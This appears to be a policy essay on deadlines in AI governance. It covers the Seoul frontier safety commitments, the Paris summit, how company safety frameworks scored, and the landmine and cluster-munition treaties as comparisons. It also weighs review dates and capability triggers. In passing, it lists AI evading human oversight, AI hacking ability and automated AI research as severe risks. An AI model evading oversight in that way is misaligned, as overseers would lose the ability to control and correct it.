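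A deadline also gives bargaining power to whoever cares least about meeting it. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the United States reportedly insisted that the final declaration not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. The United States still refused to sign. The organisers ended up with a vague text and without the signature they had most wanted.

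Missed deadlines may also make later ones less credible. A government that ignored the UN's 2026 deadline for autonomous weapons has little reason to hurry to meet Guterres's new request for an AI framework within a year. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, and failure can also motivate people to try harder. The landmine campaign, for example, won its treaty soon after official talks had collapsed.

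For AI, the most important objection to a deadline is that it may lock in the wrong rule. A compute threshold or a list of dangers can go out of date within a year or two.

### Would rules written in 2024 have missed the real risks?

Amodei thinks they probably would have. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon or act dangerously itself. But it did not know what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them.

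His main evidence is Anthropic's own safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements, he writes, a company could easily spend 95% of its compliance effort (the figure seems to be illustrative) on items that turn out to matter very little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A legislature can't rewrite a law as easily as a company can rewrite its policy.

By June 2026, the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview had convinced him that it was time for binding rules, and he expected biological risks to follow soon. He still wanted rules only for the dangers emerging at the time, and wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

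The governments that met in Seoul in May 2024 agreed that AI could pose severe risks by helping people obtain chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Neither hacking nor automated AI research, the two abilities behind the main disputes of 2026, appears in the announcement. A treaty limited to the Seoul list would therefore have missed both, as Amodei's argument predicts.

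But two months before the Seoul summit, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing had already put cyberattacks and self-improvement on their list of red lines. A flexible policy did not guarantee a better list either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped hacking as a category in February 2026. Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive gave hacking as the main reason for binding rules.

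Amodei's account is a strong argument against setting a deadline for the details of a rule, but a much weaker one against setting a deadline to create an agency that can write and revise the rules. If Congress had founded a testing agency in 2024 and let it choose the tests, the agency could have been ready for Mythos Preview.

### What the Seoul deadline produced

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds (text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The commitments were voluntary, and a company could change its approach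 as long as it publicly explained why.

Four more companies signed later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories, including ten of the original 16. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had published nothing. Campaigners set up a stricter tracker, which listed six of the original 16 as having fully kept the commitments, four as having partly kept them, and six as having fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

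The date seems to have prompted several of these frameworks. All 12 existed by March 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, so at least seven probably appeared in the three months around the summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their first frameworks before the deadline was set, so it did not prompt those.

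The deadline's effect soon wore off. In November 2025, eight signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One of the three, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), has also signed the Global Call.

Many of the frameworks were also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

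These scores are harsh because companies have had decades to learn to run nuclear plants safely and only a few years to do the same for AI. They also measure what the documents promise, not what the companies do. A fairer standard is what other AI companies have already promised. A framework that combined the best commitments from all 12 would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything.

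The Seoul text specified that it should be possible to assess whether a company had crossed its thresholds. But all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms that outsiders could check. Most also kept discretion over whether to pause, using phrases such as "may consider".

Some companies weakened their commitments after the summit. xAI had promised in February 2025 to have outsiders test its safeguards, but it dropped that promise in August and changed "would" to "may" in several other places. In September, Google DeepMind stopped citing a doubling of the pace of research as an example of when its automated-research threshold would apply. It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model added little risk compared with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes, although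 the Seoul text required companies to explain them.

The frameworks were still useful because lawmakers could build on them, as California's did with SB 53. A vague document that a company publishes on time may be worth having if a law later makes it binding.

Governments did worse with the same deadline. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU had also agreed to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. But France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and made investment its main theme. Companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the official programme included no follow-up on the Seoul promises, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration, which contained no substantial safety commitments, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*.

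Each company could finish its own framework without anyone else's consent, but the governments had to agree with each other and depended on a host that had other priorities. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) finds that each host still largely sets the agenda and that the summits have no permanent secretariat to follow up on earlier promises.

### Landmines and other weapons treaties

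In May 1996, talks on landmines ended without a ban. They were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which governments also used for their autonomous-weapons talks in 2026. In October 1996, 50 countries met in Ottawa and pledged to work towards a ban. The United States joined the pledge but would not agree to a formal deadline, according to the Wilson Center, an American research institute. In his closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by announcing that Canada would host a signing conference in December 1997. The treaty was ready in time, and 122 countries signed it there, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*.

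Axworthy built on earlier work. Campaigners had been working for a landmine ban since 1992, when most governments called the idea utopian (Williams 1999, *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*). By the time Canada set the date, supportive states including Austria, Mexico, Norway and South Africa were ready to negotiate.

The United States, Russia and China have never joined. In 1998 the American government indicated that it should be able to sign by 2006, but it did not. The treaty still has 162 members, although five countries, including Poland and the Baltic states, have withdrawn.

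Norway used the same approach for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments at a conference in Oslo agreed to conclude a ban by 2008, and countries began signing it on 3 December 2008. This suggests the landmine treaty's success was not just luck.

Waiting for every major power can keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, nine days before the Ottawa conference on banning landmines began. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years later.

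### What AI red lines lacked in 2026

| | Landmine ban, 1997 | Company frameworks, 2025 | Governments' AI thresholds, 2025 | AI red lines, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear object | Yes, one type of weapon | Clear duty to publish, but vague contents | No | Only for some bans on use |
| Willing core group | Yes, with Canada as host | Yes | Yes in Seoul, but the next host had other priorities | Twenty leaders signed an appeal, but none had publicly offered to host treaty talks |
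| Can work without the largest powers | Mostly | Yes, because each company acts alone | No | For some uses, but not for frontier development |
| Easy to check | Fairly, because mines leave stockpiles and victims | Publication is easy to check, compliance is not | Governments never got that far | Products are visible, but secret training and internal research are not |
| Result | 122 signatures on the planned date | 12 of 20 companies published by March 2025 | No shared thresholds | No agreement by 6 December |

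A core group with control of the negotiations seems to have been decisive, though there are too few cases to prove which condition matters most. Dozens of governments wanted progress both in Ottawa in 1996 and in Seoul in 2024. Canada could convene a meeting, invite any willing government and go ahead without the rest, while the governments in Seoul left the next step to France.

The campaign for AI red lines had the same weakness, because it had a deadline but no conference at which governments had agreed to bargain. It hoped for a list of red lines from the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, but the UN designed the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format" that meets for two days a year (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

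The absence of the largest powers is also a more serious problem for AI than for landmines. A country that gives up landmines removes a danger from its own territory whatever the United States does, but a country that bans the training of dangerous models may have no company able to train one. Smaller states have some power over foreign developers because they could block sales of models that cross a red line. Losing customers in Germany, Canada, Spain and Australia would cost OpenAI or Anthropic a good deal of money, but would not stop either from using such a model internally.

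### A narrow agreement, a review date or a capability trigger

Governments could start with a narrower agreement. RUSI's commentary on the Paris summit recommends separate talks on the security risks of the most advanced models, because the United States is more likely to support talks that leave out wider questions such as inclusion.

How quickly such talks could succeed would depend on their subject. Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into common minimum standards. They found that OpenAI's High threshold for hacking and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a shared standard is feasible. They would base it on expected yearly damage, calculated from the number of attacks, the chance each succeeds and the harm each success causes. The numbers are still very rough. Their starting figure for worldwide cybercrime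 is $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to justify any number. One of them works at CeSIA, which helps to run the Global Call, so this was not an opponent's excuse for delay. If negotiators had to define by the end of 2026 how much help with biological weapons is permissible, they would have to guess or use vague words. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that the phrase "meaningful uplift" identifies a real danger but is too imprecise for regulators to enforce consistently.

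Governments can agree on an uncertain limit more easily if the agreement includes a date for reviewing it. They then have to decide what happens if the review deadlocks. If the old limit stays, it will go out of date. If it lapses, a country that dislikes the limit can end it by blocking renewal, which is especially easy in a forum that works by consensus. The limit could instead tighten automatically, which would give developers and their governments a reason to negotiate. But if a threshold of 10^25 FLOP fell tenfold after a failed review, it would cover Heron Mini, which was trained with 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, even if nobody had found anything dangerous about it.

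With a capability trigger, as in the companies' if-then commitments, safeguards take effect when AI reaches a specified capability instead of on a set date, so nobody has to forecast the pace of AI. Faster progress brings the safeguards into force earlier, and the commitment imposes very little burden if progress stalls.

Someone still has to decide when the trigger has been met. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring AI progress, establishing its normal trend and checking whether a new model breaks it. This would cover all three companies' definitions, and nobody would have to predict a particular harm. However, METR and Anthropic had detailed data on the pace of progress at Anthropic and still could not determine whether it had doubled. A break may also become clear only several models later, when the response is already overdue.

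A trigger also needs institutions that can respond to it, and a deadline is better used for setting these up. Governments can decide to have inspectors, common tests and an emergency forum in place by a certain date, even though they can't schedule when AI becomes dangerous. Camelli and de Mooij propose something like this, in which governments would prepare a common framework for evaluating frontier models between the first Global Dialogue and the second, in May 2027.

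By the end of 2026, some of the likely triggers will already have been met. OpenAI has released a model with Critical hacking ability, and Anthropic has told investors that it has met its threshold for automated research. If an agreement used either company's definition, governments would have to decide as soon as it took effect what to do about models that people were using every day.
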